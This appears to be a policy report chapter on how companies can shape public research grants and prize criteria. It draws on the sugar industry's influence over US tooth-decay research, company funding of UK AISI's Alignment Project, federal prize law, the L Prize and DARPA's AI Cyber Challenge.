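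The sugar industry did not deny that sugar damages teeth. In its annual report for 1950, the Sugar Research Foundation said its ultimate aim was to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake". Between 1967 and 1970 it contributed $12,000 to a much larger project, funded mainly by chocolate and confectionery companies, to develop a vaccine against decay and an enzyme that would break up dental plaque. NIDR scientists had already tried both in animals. The enzyme showed some promise in rodents, but a vaccine had failed in hamsters, and by 1962 the scientists suggested that decay would need other measures.

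The greatest threat to the sugar industry was research that would rank foods by how much tooth decay they cause. An NIDR scientist had begun to develop an animal test for this, and in 1967 the NIDR's advisory council named changes in diet as one of three main areas for research. Foods containing sucrose (table sugar) were likely to rank near the top, given the evidence at the time.

In 1968 the foundation reorganised as the International Sugar Research Foundation, and that summer it moved its headquarters to Bethesda, Maryland, near the NIH. Its new president, Philip Ross, had previously run a research grants section at the NIDR and NIH. In September 1969 the NIDR's scientific director, Richard Greulich, spoke at one of the foundation's symposiums. He accepted that eliminating sucrose would eliminate the problem, but said this was "not practical as a public health measure".

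A month later, the steering committee for the government programme met to discuss priorities. In the same month, the foundation convened its own panel on tooth decay, which included eight of the committee's nine members, among them the NIDR's director. The ninth member, Robert Fitzgerald, had identified sucrose in his research as the biggest contributor to one common type of cavity. Even this panel recommended a study of which foods cause decay, but the foundation did not include this among the "major approaches" in its summary.

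The foundation's staff then wrote a report, *Dental Caries Research—1969*, and submitted it to the government's task force. In February 1970, after President Nixon endorsed the programme, the foundation told its scientific advisers that the link between sugar and decay might become "a purely academic issue". At an NIDR workshop the following month, Basil Bibby, a member of the government committee, reviewed 12 ways of testing foods. The participants disagreed about which was best, but nobody argued against developing a standard test. The NIDR did not include developing such a test in the call it published a year later.

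Kearns and colleagues compared the industry foundation's report with the government's call line by line, marking each line as copied, paraphrased or different. They found that 78% of the report had gone into the call, where it accounted for 110 of the 274 lines on research priorities (40%). About a third of those 110 lines were copied word for word.

The NIDR funded 17 contracts from 112 proposals. Fluoride treatments and sealants proved useful, but enzyme mouth rinses, phosphate additives and a modified sugar did not. A 1980 survey found that the burden of dental disease in children had fallen by more than 30% since the early 1970s, though 64% still had decay. Bibby recalled in 1990 that the NIDR, the main funder of American dental research, had approved only "one or two small research grants" on foods and decay, so no group had enough money to do much of this work. In the late 1970s federal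 agencies considered warning labels and limits on advertising. These proposals failed, which people later blamed on the lack of a standard test for harmful foods and on lobbying by the food, advertising and broadcasting industries.

The 78% figure does not show who had the ideas first. Greulich had told the foundation what the NIDR was considering, and eight members of the government committee had advised the foundation's panel before the foundation's staff submitted the report. The government committee's priorities in October 1969 were already close to those the foundation submitted later that year. Some of the shared text may therefore have been the government scientists' own ideas, which the industry wrote up and sent back to them.

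The missing food test is better evidence of influence, because government scientists had wanted it and the industry stood to lose from it. But officials such as Greulich may have reached the same view as the industry independently. Kearns and colleagues write that it is not clear why the NIDR thought it impractical to reduce sugar consumption. They relied on 319 documents from one collection, could not interview the people involved, and had little information on the confectionery, food and drug companies that also had an interest in the programme.

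*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (Neurath, 2025), a later history that uses more archives, reports that from 1930 the industry paid for research intended to clear sugar of blame for tooth decay or, failing that, to prevent decay without cutting sugar consumption. This supports Kearns and colleagues' account of the industry's aim, but Neurath works for a group that opposes water fluoridation, so his claims about fluoride need separate checking. By Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, the documents are strong evidence that the industry tried to change the programme, but weaker evidence that it caused the change.

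Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act a year after the call, and it would have blocked little of this. The Act would probably have required public notice and minutes for the government's committee, because its members included university professors. But it would not have covered the foundation's panel, which advised the foundation rather than the government, and it still allows a trade association to send a report to an agency.

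### Company seats on federal advisory bodies

The most prominent body of this kind is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which advises the White House on science policy. President Biden's council included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Phil Venables, then head of security at Google Cloud. In March 2026 President Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, to the council. Congress set up the more specialised National AI Advisory Committee to advise on the federal government's AI programme. Its first members, in 2022, included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google.

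Members of these bodies might recommend more money for AI safety, or a definition of it that suits their employers, but before the advice could affect a grant, the White House would have to take it up, Congress would have to provide the money, and an agency would have to write the call for proposals. The appointments give a few companies a regular opportunity to tell the government which problems are serious, and a university researcher with a different view would find that hard to match. None of the appointments is evidence that a developer has changed a safety programme.

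### Company money in Britain's Alignment Project

Britain has let frontier developers pay into a government-run grant competition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the competition, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human intentions. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, so American officials may look to the British fund as a model.

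Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers of UK AISI's Alignment Project. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, but the announcement gives no separate figures for the other companies. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 16 funders. Besides those four companies, they include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charitable funders and venture investors, but not Google or Meta.

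Nobody outside the fund can see exactly how much say the companies have, but the published rules show where they could have some.

| Decision | Who makes it | Opening for company influence |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | AISI staff, with guidance from outside advisers | Some advisers have ties to developers |
| Shortlist | AISI staff | Applicants should consider how their work fits "industry or regulatory needs" |
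| Final selection | An assessment panel, then a selection board | Each funder may score applications by its own criteria |
| Terms of the grant | The funder that pays | Company funders may use different terms from the government's |

AISI's own researchers wrote much of the agenda. UK AISI explained on the online forum LessWrong that they had chosen areas they thought the field underrated, and that the most detailed parts reflected work they and their collaborators had already done. One of these was debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer that is too difficult to check alone. Geoffrey Irving, now AISI's chief scientist, helped propose the method in 2018 while at OpenAI. An idea from a developer's laboratory can thus reach a public agenda because a researcher changed jobs, without the company asking for anything. This is not improper, and debate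 may well deserve the money, but conflict-of-interest rules do not cover this kind of influence.

UK AISI lists seven expert advisers, most of them academics, to guide the fund's direction. One, listed as unconfirmed, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, is listed as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University but also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. Nothing suggests that Bengio took part in that decision, but his case shows that advisers can have conflicts of interest unrelated to industry. Because Bengio is among the developers' best-known critics, the award is also weak evidence that company money has not kept such critics out.

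The first round drew more than 800 applications. AISI staff known as research sponsors assessed short outlines for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the sponsors did not sit on the final assessment panel, to avoid bias towards projects they had worked on. The fund awarded 60 grants. Even an independent outside panel may therefore choose only among proposals that staff have shortlisted.

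The published rules do not bar company funders from selection. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *How to apply* both let each funder in the coalition review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence selection and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. This is plausible, because AISI had published its agenda and experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals before OpenAI announced its grant. But it is OpenAI's own promise about one grant, and it does not bind Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon.

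A company's choices matter less if the fund treats all the money as one pot. If a developer picks £5 million of projects that the government would have funded anyway, the government can spend its own £5 million on the next projects in the ranking. The developer has then increased the number of grants without changing the order. If the government would not have funded those projects, the developer has moved them up the ranking and given them the prestige of a public award. An outsider would need to know who paid for each project and how the independent panel ranked it to tell which happened.

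The terms of a grant could matter more than the choice of projects. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes UK AISI, publishes its standard agreement but warns applicants that other funders may use different terms. When applicants asked whether funders had to approve publications, AISI said it would depend on the project and the source of the money. A company with a veto over publication could pay for inconvenient research and keep the results private. There is no sign that any company has asked for one, and the fund could settle the question by publishing every funder's terms.

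Companies could also influence a later round without asking for anything. The average grant in the first round was about £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would pay for about 12 projects. If officials wanted to add a theme that OpenAI disliked, such as checking whether companies keep their safety promises, they would know that they might lose that money. The best way to look for this effect would be to compare the first round's agenda with the next one's. But AISI, which had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, now considers a similar programme unlikely this year.

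OpenAI also argued in its announcement that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas. The 60 projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science, which broadly fits this division. This is a sensible use of outside talent, but if every public funder divided the work this way, the closest study of commercial models would be left to the companies that sell them. The risk is smaller in Britain because AISI tests advanced models itself. American dental researchers in the 1970s had no comparable public programme to do the work that the NIDR had left out.

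### Political appointees and the 2025 order on grants

On 7 August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order giving political appointees more power over federal grants. As Allen describes it, they may cancel any grant that is not "consistent with agency priorities". Peer reviewers' recommendations become advisory, and senior officials should not "routinely defer" to them. Eight days later the NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told its institutes not to rely on the merit rankings when choosing which grants to fund. The White House and the director also had to approve new funding opportunities.

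NIH officials already had some discretion. About half of the agency's 27 institutes and centres allowed staff to move applications up or down the list, but a former head of the NIH's review centre told Allen that such exceptions applied to fewer than 5% of grants. Harold Varmus, who led the NIH under President Clinton, did not find Bhattacharya's memo very disturbing given usual practice, but he worried about what the current administration might do with it. An NIH spokesperson said that peer review would remain the cornerstone of funding decisions.

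Allen's article is about health research, and none of its examples involves an AI company. But the order applies to all federal grants, and it would change how a developer might influence a safety programme. Previously, a developer that wanted to stop a grant had to sway several reviewers, or the career officials who normally followed their scores. Now it may need to persuade only one appointee, whom it can identify and ask to meet. The appointee may know little about AI and have no way to check what the company's experts say.

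The order also makes the first stage more important. If officials can cancel a grant for being inconsistent with agency priorities, a company that gets those priorities changed can affect grants that researchers have already won. AI researchers who expected officials to dislike a subject might also drop it before applying, leaving no rejected application as evidence. One NIH programme officer told Allen about a similar precaution, having the words "climate change" removed from a proposal on kidney disease to avoid delays.

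An appointee who distrusted developers could also use these powers against them by funding critics whom reviewers with industry ties had turned down. A legislator could do much the same with an earmark. Developers' leverage therefore depends on who holds the post and could change with each administration.

### What company advisers know

Funders have good reason to ask frontier developers what to study. The developers' staff see failures that outsiders never hear about, know which experiments are practical, and would have to apply many of the results. A programme designed without their advice might pay for work they had already done.

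In the same years as the tooth decay programme, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies onto the working group planning research into a less hazardous cigarette. Its reasons were similar, since the companies knew the product and would have to manufacture any new version. But Kearns and colleagues report that the companies opposed funding for projects that threatened them, such as programmes to help people stop smoking. They also withheld what they knew about the biological effects of smoke, so the government did not get all the expertise it had wanted in return for giving them a voice in its research.

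AI developers have more reason to cooperate than tobacco companies had, since a serious accident could ruin them. Their interests align most with the public's on questions such as how to stop criminals from misusing a model, and least on whether a model already on sale is as safe as its maker claims. An agency could reasonably give their advice more weight on the first kind of question.

Kearns and colleagues conclude that industry may have useful data to contribute but should not have the opportunity to influence research priorities. With AI, contributing data is hard to separate from influencing priorities, because a developer that reports frequent deception by its models is in effect arguing for research on deception. The agency could collect companies' evidence in writing, publish it, and then set the priorities without them. Companies might hold back commercial secrets if everything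 they submitted became public, so the agency would have to accept some evidence confidentially and publish a summary of it.

### Recusal, draft calls and pooled money

Recusal, in which people with a conflict withdraw from a decision, works well when reviewers rank applications. The rule should cover competitors too, because an Anthropic employee has an interest in a proposal to test OpenAI's models. But a rule limited to industry employees would have made no difference to the tooth decay programme, since none sat on the government's committee. Excluding anyone who had advised the industry as well would have removed eight of the nine members. AI agencies would have a similar problem if they excluded everyone who had worked for a developer or taken its money. They could instead require advisers to disclose those ties publicly, and reserve a majority of seats on priority-setting panels for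 people without them.

An agency could publish each call in draft, along with any outside submissions its staff had used and a list of topics that advisers had recommended but officials had rejected. In 1971 the list would have included the food test, and anyone could have made the comparison that Kearns and colleagues published 44 years later. Companies would comment, as they did on the Treasury's definition of research, but so would many academics, because they hope to win the grants. The main drawback is delay. The Alignment Project gave applicants six weeks from launch to deadline, and a month of consultation would have made the process much longer.

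Publishing drafts would not reveal advice that officials received by telephone unless they also kept a record of those conversations. It would also do little if commenters had no influence over the final version, so the agency would have to answer the main objections in writing, as the Treasury does when it issues a regulation.

With pooled funding, companies could pay into a common fund and have no vote on the agenda or the awards, no separate scoring and no control over publication. OpenAI's grant, as the company describes it, is fairly close to this. The Alignment Project could make OpenAI's promise a rule for every company funder and publish that rule with the next call for proposals.

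That would still leave companies free to stop paying. A five-year commitment would reduce the pressure on officials until renewal approached. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would remove the choice, but Parliament or Congress would have to pass it, and the companies would lobby over who paid and what the money could fund.

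## Who sets the criteria for prizes, and how criteria decide the winner

Prize judges compare finished work with criteria the sponsor has already published, whereas grant reviewers have to guess which project will turn out best. This leaves prize judges less room to favour anyone, but it gives more power to whoever writes the criteria. In US law, however, the conflict-of-interest rules written for prizes apply mainly to the judges.

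### How a federal agency runs a prize

The main federal prize law, 15 U.S.C. 3719 (*Prize competitions*), lets agencies offer prizes for innovation that could advance their missions. For example, the National Science Foundation (NSF) could offer $5 million for the best method of detecting deception in AI models.

NSF must "consult widely" inside and outside government when it selects the topic, and it may set up advisory committees. It could also consult frontier developers.

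NSF then writes the criteria and publishes a notice online, giving the subject, the entry rules, the amount and the basis for choosing a winner. It can't announce the prize until it has the full prize money or written commitments for it. NSF's duty to consult covers only the topic, so it need not publish draft criteria, ask for comments on them or explain why it chose one criterion over another.

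A company can win a cash prize only if it is incorporated in the United States and has its primary place of business there, and individual winners must be citizens or permanent residents. The big American developers could therefore win the money, but a British safety institute could not. The government can't acquire rights in an entrant's intellectual property without the entrant's written consent, so a developer might win with a detector that nobody else could use, unless the contest rules required entrants to release their work.

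The strictest legal rules apply to judges. They may come from private companies, but they can't work for a registered participant, have a personal or financial interest in one, or have family or financial ties to an individual who enters. Agencies must also write guidelines to keep judging panels balanced and transparent. The judging guidelines of HHS, the federal health department, apply the criminal conflict-of-interest statutes to outsiders who serve as temporary government employees. But panels created solely to judge prizes are exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its rules on open meetings and minutes.

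Companies may contribute to the prize money and to the cost of designing and running the contest. The agency may not give a donor "any special consideration" in return, and the White House science office must report private contributions and their sources to Congress every two years. The ban on special consideration forbids an agency from selling a developer a say in the criteria, but it doesn't stop an official from asking the same developer for advice because it has the most expertise.

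| Stage | Who decides | Conflict rule in the prize law |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The agency, after wide consultation | None specific to this stage |
| Criteria | The agency, perhaps with a contractor's help | None specific to this stage |
| Judging | Judges whom the agency appoints | No ties to participants; guidelines on balance and transparency |
| Funding | The agency and any donors | No special consideration for donors |

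Other laws partly fill the gap. Federal ethics rules cover officials who draft criteria, and a committee that advised on criteria would probably come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, because the exemption covers only judging panels. But, as with grants, neither would do much about advice officials received by phone.

Some prize laws openly give outsiders a role in drafting the criteria. Under an energy prize law reprinted on CustomsMobile, a website that carries the text of federal laws, an outside organisation both raises money from private donors and develops the criteria for choosing winners. The energy secretary sets the goals and has to approve the criteria. Under a marine debris law, also on CustomsMobile, a board that can draw on experts from industry develops the criteria and advises on the choice of judges. A secretary again has final approval, and would need staff who can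 spot slanted criteria.

### How a change of weights changes the winner

Suppose a prize rewards AI models that are both safe and useful, and the sponsor marks every entry from 0 to 1 on each quality. Entry A scores 0.9 on safety and 0.5 on usefulness. Entry B scores 0.6 on safety and 0.9 on usefulness. If *w* is the weight on safety, an entry's total is

*w* × safety + (1 − *w*) × usefulness.

A wins by 0.78 to 0.69 if safety has a weight of 0.7, but B wins by 0.75 to 0.70 if the weight is 0.5. If *w* is the weight on safety, A's total is 0.5 + 0.4*w* and B's is 0.9 − 0.3*w*, so they tie when *w* is 4/7, or about 0.57. A company whose model resembled B would only have to persuade the sponsor to lower the weight from 0.60 to 0.55 for B to win, and few outsiders would find that suspicious.

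The weight is only one of the choices. Suppose the safety mark is the average of two tests, one for deception and one for resistance to jailbreaks. A scores 0.95 and 0.85, and B scores 0.30 and 0.90. The table shows how the same two entries fare under different rules.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on safety, 0.3 on usefulness | 0.78 | 0.69 | A |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | B |
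| Safety multiplied by usefulness | 0.45 | 0.54 | B |
| 0.7 on safety, and usefulness must reach 0.6 | Disqualified | 0.69 | B |
| 0.7 on safety, and safety must reach 0.7 | 0.78 | Disqualified | A |
| 0.7 on safety, without the deception test | 0.75 | 0.90 | B |

The last rule helps B the most. Without the deception test, B scores higher on both safety and usefulness, so it wins whatever the weights are, and a critic could not change the result by arguing for a higher weight on safety. Similarly, reviewers in the tooth decay programme could not restore the missing food test by scoring proposals differently.

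All of this can happen even when the judges are honest. Frontier developers could also work out which rule favors them more easily than most entrants, because they already run their models on many tests. If a sponsor included a safety benchmark on which scores rise with general capability, the largest models would have an advantage on both halves of the total.

### Harrison's clocks and the astronomers

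The Longitude Act of 1714 offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree, and smaller sums for less accurate methods. The test was a voyage to the West Indies. The method also had to be "practicable and useful at sea", and commissioners, later known as the Board of Longitude, decided whether it was. They included naval officers, politicians, the Astronomer Royal, and several university professors of astronomy and mathematics.

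By the 1760s two methods had become serious candidates. John Harrison, a clockmaker, had built a watch that could keep the time of the home port during a voyage. A navigator could compare it with local time, found from the sun, and convert the difference into longitude. The earth turns one degree in four minutes, so a two-minute error on the watch put the longitude off by half a degree. Many astronomers had more trust in lunar distances, in which the navigator measured the angle between the moon and a star and looked up the corresponding time in tables.

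Harrison's watch did very well on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, but the Board did not accept the result as conclusive. Nobody had established Jamaica's longitude accurately enough, and Harrison had not declared in advance how much the watch normally gained or lost each day. The Board arranged a second trial, to Barbados, in 1764. It sent Nevil Maskelyne, an astronomer who promoted the lunar-distance method, to establish the island's longitude, and he tried out that method on the way. The watch was wrong by about 39 seconds, well inside the two-minute limit.

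Early in 1765 Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal, which made him a commissioner. That year Parliament passed a new act under which Harrison would get half of the £20,000 once he explained how the watch worked, and the other half only after other watches of the same design had been shown to work. Maskelyne then supervised a further trial at Greenwich and reported that the watch was not reliable enough. Harrison accused him of bias and appealed to King George III, and in 1773 Parliament gave him another £8,750.

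Dava Sobel's popular book *Longitude* (1995) takes Harrison's side. Historians such as Jim Bennett, Richard Dunn and Rebekah Higgitt have been much more sympathetic to the Board. One superb watch that took years to make did not show that the navy could equip its ships with them, so the Board could reasonably ask whether other craftsmen could copy it. The Board had also been paying Harrison to continue his work since 1737. Including money from Parliament, he received about £23,000 in all, more than the top prize. The astronomers' method also worked, and navigators used it alongside timekeepers for decades.

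The historians' defence is persuasive on the need for copies, but Maskelyne's position is still open to objection because he was judging a rival to a method on which much of his own reputation depended. The modern American rule might not have disqualified him, because it concerns ties to registered participants, and a judge can favour a method without entering the contest or owning any part of an entry.

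The accuracy target was clear and stayed the same for half a century. Harrison and the Board quarrelled mostly over the phrase "practicable and useful", which Parliament had left the Board to interpret. If the 1714 act had asked for three watches by different makers, Harrison would have known what he had to do, and the Board would have had less to decide.

### The lamp that Congress specified

Congress left much less to the judges in the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. The act required the Department of Energy to run the Bright Tomorrow Lighting Prize, or L Prize, for efficient lamps, and set technical targets for them. Green VC's *U.S. Department of Energy’s “L Prize” to Award Up to $20 Million* quotes from the section that set up the three categories: a replacement for the 60-watt bulb, a replacement for a common halogen reflector lamp, and a more advanced "21st Century Lamp".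 The 60-watt replacement had to produce more than 900 lumens from no more than 10 watts and last more than 25,000 hours.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) ran the L Prize competition, according to NETL's *L Prize Competition Drives Technology Innovation and Energy Savings* (2024). NETL received 2,000 lamps at its West Virginia site. Tests covered energy efficiency, colour, light output and light distribution. LEDs Magazine's *Philips wins L Prize for 60W-replacement LED lamps* (2011) reports that the Department of Energy announced Philips as the winner in August 2011, after 18 months of testing. The prize was $10 million. Two other companies had told the department they intended to enter.

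It is unclear who proposed the figures in the statute. Lamp manufacturers, including Philips, took part in negotiating the same act's efficiency standards for ordinary bulbs. Their involvement is not evidence that they drafted the prize targets or that Philips got a number it wanted, though they may well have had views on the prize too. The statutory figures were only part of the rules. A U.S. Department of Energy brochure describes them as "basic requirements", which left the department to settle the details.

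*The L Prize Process*, an article in the trade magazine *Architect*, complained that the contest had reinforced the position of "dominant market players" and had not given firms an equal chance. A small firm would have found it harder than Philips to supply thousands of lamps. But the prize was for a product that could replace bulbs in millions of homes, so evidence that a company could manufacture it was relevant. The fixed test also protected smaller firms to some extent, because an official who preferred Philips could not have passed its lamp if it had used 12 watts.

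The L Prize targets left the lamp's price open. When Philips won, people in the industry were still asking what the lamp would cost, although the prize's technical committee thought it would be viable in a competitive market. A sponsor that measures efficiency and lifetime will get an efficient, long-lasting lamp, but may have to wait for a cheap one. The U.S. Department of Energy's *L Prize 60W Replacement Competition* says that the winning entry pushed the whole industry towards a clear target. That is the sponsor's own assessment, and LED lamps were improving quickly anyway.

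### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, is the nearest thing to a large public prize for AI safety. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, organized it with ARPA-H, a similar agency for health. Teams built AI systems to find and repair security flaws in widely used software without human help. Using AI for security work would count as AI safety research only under a broad definition, but the challenge shows how a federal sponsor designs a contest that depends on frontier developers' models.

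*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines the final using the organisers' documents and database, the teams' code, and discussions with the organisers and all the finalists. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked unaided for about 143 hours. The scored part contained 48 projects, with 63 known flaws to find. The organisers gave points for four kinds of result, according to how much of a software developer's time each would save or waste.

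| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| A patch that repairs the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| An input that triggers the flaw, which proves it exists | 1 to 2 |
| A correct judgement on whether an automated warning is real | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

A system got full points for an immediate result and half for one at the last minute. Inaccuracy also lowered the score, by a tiny amount for a system that was right 90% of the time, 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%. These figures fit a penalty equal to the error rate raised to the fourth power (0.5⁴ is about 0.06, and 0.6⁴ about 0.13), so occasional mistakes made little difference but submitting many wrong guesses lowered the score noticeably.

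Team Atlanta, led by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, won with 392.8 points. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, came second and third with 219.4 and 210.7. Theori lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty and Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Without the penalty, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by about 227 to 220. DARPA paid $3 million for second place and $1.5 million for third, so the penalty cost Theori $1.5 million.

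The points awarded for patches also affected the ranking. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for proving that flaws existed, more than any team except Team Atlanta. It came sixth overall because it earned only 14.2 points for patches, largely due to a bug in how its system submitted them. With the same performances, it would have come second if only finding flaws had counted, though the teams would presumably have built different systems under different rules.

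Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to the stability of their systems. Three systems had severe failures during the final. One project alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have caused both Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems to fail. The organisers had set out to reward systems that find and repair flaws, but the final scores also depended heavily on which systems kept running. Stability is reasonable to test in a tool that has to work unattended, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to which team had the best ideas.

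#### What the AI companies contributed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI collaborated with DARPA on the contest. When DARPA announced it in 2023, it said the companies would make their technology and expertise available to competitors. In the final, each team had $50,000 of credit for language models and $85,000 for computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that the systems could use the internet during the rounds only to reach commercial models approved by the organisers and other resources they needed.

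There is good evidence that the companies supplied tools, but no comparable evidence that they influenced the criteria. Zhang and colleagues explain the points by reference to the work of software developers. They took the reasons for the design from the organisers, who confirmed the account, but such an account might omit an informal suggestion from a company. The study's authors are also close to the contest, since some work at institutions that fielded finalists and three list Microsoft as an affiliation. However, none of the four companies was a finalist, and it is hard to see why any of them would have cared whether a patch earned six points or five.

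The companies that supplied the models had more reason to care about DARPA's earlier decision to build the contest around language models, which gave them a public demonstration of what their products could do. Teams in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a decade before, had competed without language models. The decision was sensible given how quickly the models were improving, and lobbying is not needed to explain it. But in a contest to find faults in the companies' own models, they would have a direct interest in the scoring, and their role in this contest would be a poor precedent.

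### What a target fixed in advance prevents

Supporters of prizes believe that a target fixed in advance keeps influence out, and they are right about the period after the target is published. Officials who have announced that a lamp must use no more than 10 watts can't easily decide later that 12 is close enough. Publication also gives critics written criteria to challenge, which they would not have if officials simply picked a winner.

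A company with influence will therefore try to use it before the sponsor publishes the criteria. That may be easier than influencing judges, because no entries exist yet and a request for a different test sounds like technical advice. As the scoring example shows, a rule that suits the company's model is enough, even if it doesn't mention the company.

Sponsors can also change or suspend a prize after announcing it. Parliament changed Harrison's terms in 1765. The Department of Energy suspended the L Prize for reflector lamps in January 2011, saying it wanted to apply lessons from the first category. In the semifinal of DARPA's competition, a system could get credit for a patch only if it had first proved the flaw itself, which hurt systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. The organisers therefore changed the rules for the final and tested each patch against every team's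 proofs, which was a clear improvement.

A carefully designed prize can still have bad rules. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) mentions a competitor in the Cyber Grand Challenge who simulated an entry that did nothing and concluded that it would have come third, without finding, exploiting or repairing a single flaw. That ranking is the competitor's own estimate, but it is a useful warning to anyone planning to reduce the safety of an AI model to one number. A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by some measures, and a formula could rank it above one that is safe and helpful.

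### AI prize bills in Congress

Two bills would create federal prizes for AI safety research. On 3 December 2025, U.S. Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025). It would require the Department of Homeland Security to run at least one prize for interpretability and one for adversarial robustness, a model's ability to resist attacks that would make it produce wrong or harmful answers. The bill authorises $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030.

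The homeland security secretary would write the criteria after consulting four other officials and "any industry expert" from the American AI sector whom the secretary considered relevant. For the robustness prize, the secretary would also consult the heads of agencies with relevant expertise. The bill does not require the secretary to consult university researchers or independent safety groups, though the general prize law would still require wide consultation on topics. The secretary could also hire a for-profit company to "design and administer" either prize, and the bill does not bar a frontier developer's business partner from that role.

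Some of the bill's criteria could favour large developers. For interpretability, the secretary must consider how likely the research is to create standards in government or industry. A method that Google or OpenAI has already adopted is more likely to become a standard than an equally good one from a university. The robustness prize is for "capable" models that resist attack, so an entrant needs a capable model. But the secretary must also consider how broadly the principles behind an entry apply, which should help researchers whose methods work on many companies' models.

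The other bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, would put NSF in charge of a much wider programme. Its 16 categories cover subjects such as health, agriculture and space, and the last includes safety, interpretability and robustness. Winners would receive at least $1 million each, or at least $10 million in a required contest on cancer. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* reports that an earlier version, introduced in 2024, failed to advance in either chamber.

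Under the bill, NSF would have to seek public input on which challenges to choose. It would then set and publish the success metrics and testing procedures itself, and would not have to seek comments on a draft. It could consult private companies with experience of large prizes, including on how to test and judge entries. Companies could also contribute money, but NSF could not take their support into account "in determining the winners". That wording does not mention drafting the metrics. The bill relies on the general prize law, whose broader ban on special consideration should still apply, but adding the criteria to the bill's wording would be a simple way to remove the doubt.

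Neither bill has made much progress. The American Institute of Physics's tracking pages from May and June, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026) and *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), record no action after introduction. The prize bill was not among the ten AI bills that the House Science Committee took up on 25 June (Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*, 2026). It was also absent from the committee's July meeting (House Science Committee, *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326*, 2026).

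The *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a broad bill by Representative Ted Lieu, also has a section on AI prize competitions. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors the House version of the Grand Challenges bill with Lieu, said in September that other AI bills might be combined into a package for a floor vote in December. None of them had reached the floor by then, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Congress could add a prize to such a package, but for now agencies that want to offer one have to use their existing powers.

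### Hidden tests, independent judges and public comment

A sponsor can keep its test questions secret until entries are in. This stops teams from tuning their systems to the answers, and a company that helped draft the general criteria would not know the questions. DARPA's organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that language models would not have seen the answers in training. They also held three unscored practice rounds on a separate set of projects.

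Keeping the test questions secret doesn't fix a bad choice of subject, though. If the sponsor has decided not to test for deception, it will go untested even if the questions about jailbreaks are secret. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing a slanted test in time to object. The sponsor can partly address this by publishing the kinds of question and their weights at the start, and every question after the contest. DARPA's organisers are releasing their challenges and the finalists' systems, so anyone will be able to check how the scoring worked.

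If entries send hidden questions to a commercial model during the test, the company that runs the model receives them, and they may leak. The sponsor could require such companies not to store or read that traffic or, where a company agrees, run the model on the sponsor's own computers.

Independent judges matter most when the criteria leave room for opinion, as "practicable and useful" did. When a computer adds up the points, a judge has little room to bias the result. The federal rule also has a gap that would matter for AI. An OpenAI employee could judge a contest in which university teams competed to find faults in OpenAI's models, as long as OpenAI was not a registered participant and the employee had no disqualifying tie to any team. Congress could close the gap by extending the rule to any company whose products the entries use or test.

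The same rule should cover people who draft criteria. As with grant priorities, a milder version would let people with ties to a developer give written advice, which the sponsor would publish. They could not vote on the weights or on which tests to include. Their employers could still enter, but other teams would know what those employers had asked for.

Public comment on draft criteria seems the most valuable of the three safeguards, because it is the only one that applies to the choice of what to measure. Entrants would dominate the comments, as companies did when the Treasury revised the definition of research. But nearly every company that claims a tax credit gains from a looser definition, whereas a prize rule that helps one entrant usually hurts another, so rivals have a reason to expose each other's requests. That rivalry helps less when all the large developers want the same thing,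 such as exempting products already on sale from testing. University teams and safety groups would then have to object, and the sponsor should have to answer them in writing.

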